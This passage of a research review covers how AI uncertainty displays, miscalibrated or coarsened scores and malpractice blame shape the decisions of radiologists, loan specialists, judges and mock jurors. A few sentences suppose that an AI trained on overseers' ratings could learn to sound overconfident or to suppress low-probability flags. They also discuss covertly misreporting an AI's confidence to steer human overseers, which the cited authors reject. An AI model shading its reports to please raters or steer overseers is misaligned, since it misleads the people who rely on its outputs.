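The gains from adding probabilities to a recommendation can be small. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify 32 plants and animals in photographs. Everyone saw an AI's ranked list of possible labels, and about half also saw a percentage and a colored bar for each one. Accuracy was 57% with the probabilities and 52% without them, while confidence was almost the same, at 58% and 56%.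 Both groups would have done better by always choosing the AI's first suggestion, which was right 59% of the time. Because the percentages and bars appeared together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus et al., 2026) compared decimal numbers with traffic-light colors. In the experiment, 104 people answered customer-service emails using AI-ranked replies. The two groups found the task about equally demanding, but their performance differed when the AI made mistakes. The format may therefore matter most when an overseer needs to catch an error. Using colors also means someone must choose the cutoffs. A light that turns red at 50% shows the same color for a 5% risk as for a 30% risk, although the public's threshold in the 1,000 cases lies between the two.

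Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, found that healthcare professionals who plan staffing often misinterpreted 95% prediction intervals and became less confident in their decisions. They also cite earlier work on a skin cancer screening task, in which people shown frequencies, such as "8 out of 100", adjusted their reliance on the AI more appropriately.

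Expressing uncertainty in words can help considerably if the system does it in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge recorded moves from a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out. Those shown only the AI's usual short message accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell them from correct ones. Others saw a precise description of the chosen piece, along with an expression of doubt whenever the AI was wrong. They accepted 36% of the wrong moves but still 74% of the correct ones.

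The researchers used the correct answers, which no working system would have, to decide where to place these expressions of doubt. The 36% is therefore the rate at which people overlooked or overruled a warning that was always justified. When the researchers instead placed the warnings according to the AI's own uncertainty, which identified its errors only slightly better than chance, participants deferred to the warnings without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such warnings can do more harm than good.

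### Chance and lack of knowledge

A single probability can conceal two sources of uncertainty. Rollwagen and colleagues distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance variation that the system cannot reduce, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what it has learned. Suppose a system reports an 8% risk of a disease for each of two patients. Its data include thousands of people like the first patient, 8% of whom had the disease. The second patient is unusual, and the system assigns equal probability to a 2% risk and a 14% risk.

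If the overseer has to decide immediately, a threshold of 10% means not acting for either patient. But another test would be useful if it could establish which risk applies to the second patient. If a missed case counts nine times as much as unnecessary action, acting on a 14% risk has an expected loss of 0.86 units, compared with 1.26 for not acting. The test would save 0.40 units half the time, so it is worth up to 0.20 units on average, whereas learning more about the first patient's risk group is worth nothing.

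None of the experiments in this section tested whether people use this distinction well. A display that shows it would give the overseer a reason to order another test instead of acting at once. It could also give an overseer who wants to act an excuse, because "the risk could be as high as 14%" sounds above the threshold even though the average is below it. A system could reduce this problem by reporting the 8% average first and adding that a particular test would narrow the range.

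### Stated confidence that is too high or too low

When an AI states its confidence, people tend to accept confident answers and reject hesitant ones, whether or not the confidence is justified. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 20 logic puzzles to 184 people. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. When its confidence matched its correctness, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice. When the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right, accuracy rose by two points.

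Showing low confidence was especially harmful when the AI was right. Participants whose first answer was wrong rejected correct suggestions labeled "low confidence" more often than they accepted them. They also rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence, so a developer who relied on user ratings would have a reason to make the AI sound confident.

Fregosi and colleagues call an answer "calibrated" if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. In the usual sense, a system is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The other 20% would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. The 18-point difference is therefore better evidence of discrimination, here telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, than of calibration in the usual sense.

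Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested discrimination more directly. They asked 110 people which of four colors was most common in a moving display of dots, and let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's choice and its confidence. Four versions of the AI were each right 66% of the time but differed in how often a correct answer carried higher confidence than an incorrect one. That share ranged from 50% of such pairs (chance) to 99%, and as it rose, participants' final accuracy rose from 67% to 69%, 73% and 78%. A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence discriminated almost perfectly, so participants could tell when to ignore it, and they also reached 78%.

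With practice, people can learn to correct for an AI that consistently exaggerates its confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI's answer about colored dots was correct, given its stated confidence. The dots were evenly divided between the colors, so participants could rely only on that confidence. After each judgment, they learned the correct answer and earned one cent if they were right.

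| The AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centered correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people handled an overconfident or underconfident AI as well as one whose confidence was centered correctly. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of the people who faced it never learned to use it reliably. This agrees with the earlier argument that an overseer can undo a fixed distortion but not one that changes from case to case. But the conditions were unusually favorable. An ideal observer could have reached 97% accuracy, the distortion never changed, and people got immediate feedback, unlike a judge who detains a defendant.

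### The level of detail in a language model's answer

A language model's answer can contain many claims, some much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) studied how much detail to give when showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions and a model's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept the answer.

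| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the model | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, while scores for the whole answer or for each step made them less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also checked less. They clicked a link on about 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group shown no uncertainty. One participant said that checking seemed unnecessary because the tool had already summarized the key information.

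Besides differing in detail, the displays used scores produced in different ways. The scores for words came from the probabilities with which the model generated them, while the other scores came from asking the model how uncertain it was. Villavicencio and colleagues also kept the overconfidence typical of current models. Better estimates might have improved accuracy, but the drop in checking would still be a concern, because an institution often appoints an overseer to look for evidence that the system lacks.

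### When a miscalibrated display helps

Two experiments found that people can do better with a display that misstates the AI's confidence, though one display overstated it and the other understated it. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to advice, then altered the AI's stated confidence to improve their final answers. In tests with hundreds of participants on four tasks involving images, text and tables, making a well-calibrated AI appear more confident than it was could increase both the accuracy of people's final answers and their confidence in them. This is probably because people often give good advice too little weight, and the exaggeration compensates.

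In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), people learned to make better judgments on their own by seeing predictions from an underconfident AI. The 300 participants, all novices, estimated the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They first judged 100 cells and learned whether each was cancerous. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each judgment. Finally, they took a test without the AI or feedback. Their chance of winning a $4 bonus depended on the squared error of their test answers.

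Every participant saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% because the AI had learned from human probability judgments. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%. A third group saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous."

Only the group with the original, overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average squared gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 0.063 to 0.041, so the typical gap shrank from roughly 25 to 20 percentage points. The gap hardly changed in the other two groups. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, and no group's discrimination improved reliably more than another's.

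The participants had learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells to be less certain about. At the start, almost half of their answers were at or below 10%, or at or above 90%, far too many for people who were right about 70% of the time. The overcautious AI's answers were an example of the restraint they needed. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that people's confidence moves toward the AI's. Whether this helps depends on where a person starts. Someone who is overconfident but still less confident than the AI becomes worse calibrated by moving toward it. A novice who is too cautious might likewise become worse calibrated by learning from an overcautious AI. The test took place in the same session as the training, so the improvement may not last.

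Neither result transfers easily to an overseer for whom one error is worse than the other. Moving every probability toward or away from 50% leaves it on the same side of 50%, so the best decision doesn't change when the two errors are equally bad. But it can move a probability across a threshold of 10% or 2% and change the decision. The table shows how both distortions affect the 1,000 cases if the overseer takes the displayed number at face value. The cautious display replaces the odds with their square root, and the exaggerated display squares them.

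| Display | 1%, 5% and 30% appear as | Public cost, overseer at 9 to 1 | Public cost, overseer at 49 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1%, 5%, 30% | 259 | 409 |
| Cautious | 9%, 19%, 40% | 409 | 949 |
| Exaggerated | 0.01%, 0.3%, 16% | 259 | 259 |

The cautious display makes rare dangers look common. An overseer who shares the public's ratio now acts on the 5% cases, and one who considers a miss 49 times as bad acts on every case. The exaggerated display gives the public its best result with both overseers, but only because it hides the 5% risks from the more fearful overseer, as the secret correction did earlier. It would also lead an overseer who considers a miss 9 times as bad to ignore any case with a true risk between 10% and 25%, though none of the 1,000 cases fall in that range.

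*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects covert misreporting and recommends keeping the calibrated probability available alongside any version altered for teaching. A hospital could follow this advice by using the cautious display in training exercises, telling trainees that it understates the AI's certainty, and showing exact probabilities for real patients.

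## Experiments with radiologists, loan officers and mock jurors

Radiologists and loan officers who take part in experiments have training and working habits that students and online volunteers lack. Researchers can pay them for accuracy but cannot expose them to a real lawsuit, so the experimental evidence on blame comes from members of the public acting as jurors.

### What radiologists did with an AI's probabilities

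In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probability for each possible finding, or both. They used a slider to give their own probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

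The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness. In the largest, with 159 radiologists, nobody saw the same patient twice, so the researchers could not see how a doctor's opinion of a given X-ray changed. Another 33 radiologists, in Vietnam, read each of 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look. Average performance was similar in all three designs.

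Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI separated positive from negative cases better than 78% of the radiologists did. An ideal combination of the AI's score and a radiologist's opinion would have done better than 86% of them.

Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history cut the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%. The AI improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others, and these effects cancelled out. Its probabilities helped when they were close to zero and did harm when they were in the middle of the scale. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already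 confident that a finding was absent.

Distrust is an unlikely explanation. The researchers described the AI's record to the radiologists and showed them 50 examples of its output, and only 16% said afterward that they thought the AI was inaccurate. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Counting the same X-ray twice

A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray have overlapping evidence. To see how radiologists combined the two opinions, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this formula to their estimates:

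log odds with the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's score + *d* × log odds without the AI.

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would use a likelihood ratio that measures only what the AI adds to their own assessment. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's assessment far less weight than their own. The formula also fitted best with a likelihood ratio that ignores the overlap between the two assessments, as if the AI had examined a different X-ray.

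Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself leave a radiologist worse off, because the estimate would still move in the right direction. Ignoring the overlap can make the estimate worse. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and then the AI reports 30%. Because 30% is well above the base rate, the radiologist takes it as further evidence for the finding and, with the estimated weights, raises the probability to 50%. But the AI's score already reflects the shadow. If the AI usually gives such shadows 60%, a score of 30% suggests that this one is harmless, and the radiologist should have gone below 40%.

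The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap would send radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, seeing the AI's score increased their average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, where the model predicts a move in the right direction without overshooting, the average error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining cases, it rose by 3.2 points.

The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, so telling an overseer what evidence a system relies on does not prevent double counting. A system could instead collect the radiologist's estimate first and combine it with its own, an approach similar to the aligned scores described earlier. Agarwal and colleagues caution that people might then report their estimates strategically. A doctor who wanted to order a test could overstate the first estimate to raise the combined one.

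### Signs of caution without a lawsuit

A doctor who fears being sued for a miss might let an AI raise an estimate but never lower it. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which the radiologist reports the higher of their own probability and the AI's. It did not fit, because the radiologists lowered their estimates on average when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This is evidence against a fixed habit of revising only upward, but it cannot show what the same radiologists would do at work, because these patients came from old records and could not sue.

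The treatment recommendations imply that the median radiologist considered a miss only twice as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of about 33%. In the study of pneumonia in veterans' emergency departments described earlier, the average ratio was 6.71 to 1. Real consequences may explain some of this difference, but the studies covered different findings and used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

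The lower ratio also limits what the experiment can show about more fearful overseers. Someone with a threshold of 10% needs to tell a 5% risk from a 15% risk, but the main analysis groups all AI scores below 20% together. The slider's verbal labels, which followed wording common in radiology reports, would also cause problems. They used "highly unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, "very unlikely" for 10 to 30% and "unlikely" for 30 to 50%. A doctor with a threshold of 10% should act on findings that the report calls "very unlikely," and would find it hard to explain to a jury why they had not.

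### Dividing cases between the radiologist and the AI

Since the radiologists combined the two opinions badly, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a hospital assigned each case to the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI. They did this for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, and assumed a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. When the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's score.

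This arrangement avoids double counting by removing the overseer from about half the cases, which a hospital or regulator may not accept. The calculation also relies on the radiologists' own ratio of about 2 to 1. With a ratio of 9 to 1, the best division could be quite different.

Other researchers have since reanalyzed the data. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) covered 15 findings, whereas the main analysis by Agarwal and colleagues covered two. Martin counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' estimate. By this standard, accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. That measure lets overconfidence on some cases cancel out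 underconfidence on others. When Martin compared confidence with accuracy separately in ten bands, which is closer to the usual meaning of calibration, the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI slowed the radiologists by about 4%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which fits a model of delegation to the same data, attributes the slowdown partly to reviewing the AI's output and entering information.

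Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, used these radiologists' responses in one test of a method that extends omniprediction to human advisers. Their model learns how people's answers change with the way a system presents its output. A designer can then choose when to consult a person, what to show them and how to combine the answers, and can change the weight given to errors or to the person's time without retraining the model. The method's policies matched or beat the alternatives the researchers tried. A hospital could use such a method to see how the best display changes with the relative weight of the two kinds of error, if its data include doctors' responses to each display it is considering.

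### Hiding detail from loan officers

Instead of withholding the AI's output, a designer can report it less precisely. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) explain that this can help even when the designer and the overseer want the same decisions, because a vague message can correct for the way people combine evidence.

In the invented cases below, a loan officer should approve an applicant if the chance of repayment is above 50%. The AI gives each applicant a score, which is its estimate of that chance. It has already taken into account everything the officer can see, so the officer would do best to follow it, but instead averages the score with their own estimate. The officer sees either the exact score or a message that it is above or below 50%. Scores average 80% for applicants above the cutoff and 25% for those below it.

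| Officer's own estimate | AI's score | Average and decision with the exact score | Average and decision with the message | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 45%, deny | 55%, approve | Approve |
| 70% | 45% | 57.5%, approve | 47.5%, deny | Deny |
| 10% | 95% | 52.5%, approve | 45%, deny | Approve |

In the first two rows, the message combines a borderline score with more extreme ones, which is enough to change the officer's mind. In the last row, it weakens a score that would have changed the officer's mind by itself. Coarsening helps overall if cases like the first two are more common than cases like the last.

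Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if an officer combines evidence incorrectly and the designer knew the officer's own estimate in each case, some message with only two possible values would always work better than the exact score. Designers rarely know that estimate. Without it, the best single cutoff is close to the point at which someone who had only the AI's score would change their decision, as long as moving the cutoff slightly would not much change who follows the message, and the people who follow it see roughly the same mix of cases as everyone else. Someone with only the score would change their decision at 50% when the two errors are equally bad and at 10% when a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

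To test the idea, the researchers recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice decisions, each specialist judged 50 real applications, ten in each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. A decision was correct if the specialist approved someone who had repaid on time or denied someone who had not.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
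|---|---|
| Whether the AI's score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| The exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

With the cutoff of 50, the share of correct decisions was 4 percentage points higher than with exact scores and 6 points higher than with no AI. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with it than with exact scores. They did about as well with the cutoffs of 30 and 70 as with no AI, so simplicity alone does not explain the gain. After Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for differences among the applications, the advantage over exact scores was 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.4, so the true advantage could be quite small.

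Even with the best display, the specialists did worse than the AI alone, which would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. Where the law or an institution requires a person to decide, coarsening can recover some of the lost accuracy, but this trial provides no evidence that the person improves the decisions.

The trial also rewarded both kinds of correct decision equally, and most specialists approved applicants they thought more likely than not to repay. But when Dreyfuss and Hoong asked them to choose a cutoff for the AI, many chose one above 50. The researchers suggest that lenders train staff to pick out clearly good applicants, and that the specialists were following this training. An overseer who can adjust a system's cutoff may therefore set it with the caution they learned on the job, even where the job's usual penalties don't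 apply.

The specialists' preferences were also not a reliable guide to what worked for them. Given a choice at the end, 69 wanted the exact score, 45 wanted a yes-or-no message and 35 wanted no AI. About half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no message asked for the exact score. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a cutoff for each person based on their past decisions would raise accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. They registered a trial with 200 to 300 specialists to test personalized cutoffs (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*).

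A designer who used the 10% cutoff without considering the overseer's personal costs could make matters worse. An overseer with a cost ratio of 49 to 1 would then act on all 1,000 cases, as in the earlier example of open pooling.

### Fact-checkers who did better with exact scores

An experiment with online fact-checkers reached a different conclusion about coarsening. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measured how often people correctly judged a statement true or false after seeing an AI's calibrated probability that it was true, and plotted this accuracy against the probability shown. The shape of the curve determines whether a designer should merge scores.

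For example, suppose people are right 70% of the time when they see a score of 60%, and 88% of the time when they see 90%. If the two groups are equally large, overall accuracy is 79%. If people are right 76% of the time when they see 75%, merging the groups and reporting 75% for both lowers overall accuracy by three points. The fact-checkers' curve bent upward in this way, so exact scores were best whenever people had to make every decision. A "stoplight" with three levels did about as well.

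The fact-checkers in one experiment had information that the AI lacked, but the loan specialists in the other did not. The method used with the fact-checkers assumes that people respond only to the average probability a message implies. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this assumption is false when a person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, as the radiologists' did. Coarsening therefore looks most promising when the overseer has little to add, but in those cases there is also the least reason to let the overseer decide.

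That situation may be becoming more common. The fact-checkers worked with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced its scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, they estimated that the best combination of people and AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

None of these participants risked blame for a mistake. In a 2025 NEJM AI study of blame, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked US adults to judge a radiologist in a hypothetical lawsuit. One group of 652 read about a missed brain bleed, and another of 682 read about a missed cancer. Bernstein explains in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that the researchers chose cases a real jury might hear.

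Each person read one of five versions. In one, the radiologist had used no AI. In the others, an AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and the text either did or did not give the AI's error rate. For an AI that flagged the abnormality, this was the false discovery rate, the share of its positive flags that are wrong. For one that missed it, this was the false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The table shows how many sided with the patient, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

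| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, an AI flag raised the share of mock jurors siding with the patient by almost 17 percentage points compared with no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share fell by only six points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An AI flag could make the radiologist's legal position much worse, but an AI miss did little to improve it when jurors weren't told the AI's error rate. This supports the assumption, in models where advice changes the overseer's penalties for errors, that missing something the advice flagged carries an extra penalty.

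It also gives overseers a reason to dislike low-probability flags. A doctor who expects to dismiss a case is safer if the AI never flagged it. If developers train the system on such doctors' ratings, it could learn to suppress these flags. One would expect doctors who fear a miss to have the opposite effect, leading the system to overstate probabilities.

Stating the error rates reduced blame substantially for the bleed and less for the cancer. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that jurors may have seen the two conditions and their outcomes as differing in severity. The researchers think that error rates make people more forgiving by reminding them that AI is imperfect. That fits the 50% figure, but the 1% figure could instead reduce blame by making it seem reasonable for the radiologist to agree with a highly reliable negative result. The experiment cannot distinguish between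 these explanations.

Each participant judged the case alone from a short written description. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and reach a joint verdict, and most malpractice claims settle before a verdict. The percentages are better evidence of the direction of people's reactions than of any doctor's chance of losing in court.

The study also covers only misses. It cannot show whether jurors would blame a doctor for a needless operation after an AI had advised against it, so it cannot be used to estimate a cost ratio. A survey of 2,000 US adults comes closer to testing blame for acting, because it asked them to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give standard or nonstandard treatment. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who follow advice to give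 nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people assume. If the same is true of needless precautions, an AI's flag would protect doctors who act from lawsuits as well as expose those who don't. Consistent with this, far more doctors in the survey described earlier thought they could easily be sued for omitting a test than for ordering an unnecessary one.

### Error rates as evidence and as legal protection

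An overseer can use an error rate to judge how far to trust a flag. If a jury will also hear the rate, it changes how bad a miss would be for the overseer. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose a doctor counts a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, a miss as 9 out of concern for the patient, and a lost lawsuit as another 40. Assume that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit and that the doctor's chance of losing equals the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient.

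If the AI flagged the bleed and the jury won't hear its error rate, the doctor loses 9 + 0.729 × 40 = 38.2 units from a miss. The doctor's threshold for acting is then 1/39.2, or 2.6%. If the jury will hear that half of the AI's flags are wrong, the loss falls to 9 + 0.488 × 40 = 28.5 units, and the threshold rises to 3.4%.

Suppose the doctor already knows that half of the flags are wrong. The doctor examines a flagged scan and sees no bleeding, which is 30 times as likely without a bleed as with one. The probability of a bleed falls from 50% to 3.2%. The doctor orders another scan if the jury won't hear the error rate, but not if it will. The doctor's estimate of the probability is the same in both cases, so only the expected blame has changed the decision.

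If the public's threshold is 10%, another scan is unnecessary, so disclosure improves the decision, though it closes only a small part of the gap between 2.6% and 10%. Disclosure can affect doctors' behavior only if they expect the court to hear the figure. A hospital could encourage that expectation by recording the figure alongside each result.

Telling jurors a single error rate for all flags can also make a doctor's decision to ignore a strong warning look reasonable. Suppose an AI gives half of its flagged scans a probability of 95% and the other half a probability of 5%. Half of its flags are wrong, and if jurors heard only that figure, dismissing a 95% flag would look as reasonable as dismissing a 5% flag. A designer could also lower the cutoff for flagging, which would normally increase the share of false flags and make it easier for doctors to justify ignoring all of them. Recording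 each scan's probability, along with evidence that the system is calibrated, would avoid both problems. The experiment did not test whether jurors respond to such a probability as they do to an error rate.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI

Hospitals can also reduce how much blame a doctor expects by having the doctor examine a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The same research group tested this with the brain bleed case in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, all 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist had missed it. About 75% (106 of 142) sided with the patient when told that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when told that the radiologist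 had examined it both before and after.

Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, or just for looking twice. The study's design does not separate these explanations, because the radiologist who formed an opinion first also did more work. Like the earlier experiment, it covers only misses and uses a written case without deliberation. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

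Blaming doctors less could benefit patients by making it safer for doctors to disagree with AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that doctors now have strong incentives not to disagree, which leads to follow-up tests, anxiety and higher costs for patients. Bernstein, interviewed in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), expects double reading to take longer and leaves it to each practice to weigh the extra time against the legal risk.

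An earlier experiment suggests that the main drawback of recording an opinion before seeing the AI's results may be that people become less open to other opinions, rather than that they take longer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's results from the start, and others first recorded a provisional opinion. Those who recorded an opinion first took about as long as the others and rarely changed it afterward. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

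In that experiment the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its results from the start only slightly improved their diagnoses, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's results may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly while the AI and the doctor are about equally good. As the AI improves, a doctor who is reluctant to revise a first opinion will miss more findings that the AI caught, and jurors may be more lenient about those misses.

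A written first opinion can also count against the radiologist. If a radiologist first suspects a bleed and then defers to an AI that finds nothing, the record will show the earlier suspicion. Radiologists who anticipate this could protect themselves by recording some suspicion about every scan, which would make their first opinions of little use to the AI or to anyone checking its work.

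## Records from courts, hospitals and weather services

Judges, immigration officers, hospital staff and forecasters face real penalties for mistakes, unlike participants in experiments, and their records show how people use advice when they face such penalties. Institutions rarely assign advice at random, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which similar cases receive different advice because of a policy change or a sharp cutoff.

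### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge can release the defendant without payment or require money bail, which keeps people in jail if they can't pay. Requiring bail is the protective step, and a miss occurs when a defendant released without payment skips court or commits another crime. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that only misses ever come to light.

From March 2011, court officers in Kentucky scored each defendant from 0 to 24 with a checklist of twelve questions, mostly about criminal history. An officer then described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided within minutes. The officer could tell the judge that the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the score itself.

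In June 2011, a new state law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law didn't change how risk was scored, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk." It covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously waived money bail in only 32%. A cutoff of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice, but the legislature chose 14, which reflected its own view of the two errors.

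In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tested two predictions about this recommendation. If recommendations only convey information about risk, it should have changed nothing, because judges already had access to the risk levels. But it could change decisions if advice to be lenient lets a judge share the blame for a miss with the legislature. This second possibility is the counterpart of the McLaughlin and Spiess model, in which a miss is worse for an overseer who went against advice to act.

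A made-up example shows how the second explanation would work. A judge counts a needless demand for bail as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 19, of which 10 are blame. The judge therefore demands bail when the risk is above 1/20, or 5%. If the recommendation removes the blame, a miss counts as 9 units and the threshold rises to 10%. Defendants with a risk between 5% and 10% are now released without paying bail, although the judge considers them as risky as before.

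Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases before and after the law, using about 131,000 cases. Relative to the high-risk group, lenient decisions rose by 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%. They rose at every score from 0 to 13.

The second comparison covers only defendants near the cutoff. Those with 13 and 14 points were nearly alike, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. Defendants with 13 also had a different risk label and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in lenient decisions from the later one. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges were lenient just below each boundary than just above it.

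| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk, where the recommendation ends | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate risk, with the same advice on both sides | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Judges were lenient with 16% of defendants who had 14 points, so an increase of 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40%. But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional before, so some of the increase could come from judges who were hearing the levels for the first time.

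The gap at the lower boundary can help correct for this. Advice is the same on both sides of that boundary, so the gap should depend on how often judges used the labels. Before the law, the gap was 80% of its later size, which suggests that judges used the labels in about 80% of cases. If they used them equally often at the upper boundary, the label can account for at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points, of the gap there. The remaining 20% of cases then account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, a rise of roughly 30 to 40% in lenient decisions.

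This range does not account for error in the estimated gaps. The data cover less than three months before the law, and the change of 2.0 points at the lower boundary could be due to chance, so the share of judges who used the levels is uncertain. Albright also looked at decisions about people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a label that these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

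That check also weakens another explanation. Judges heard "moderate" without a percentage, so they might have taken the recommendation as a sign that moderate risk was lower than they had thought. This could explain part of the change near the cutoff, but it could hardly explain the change for people with no record.

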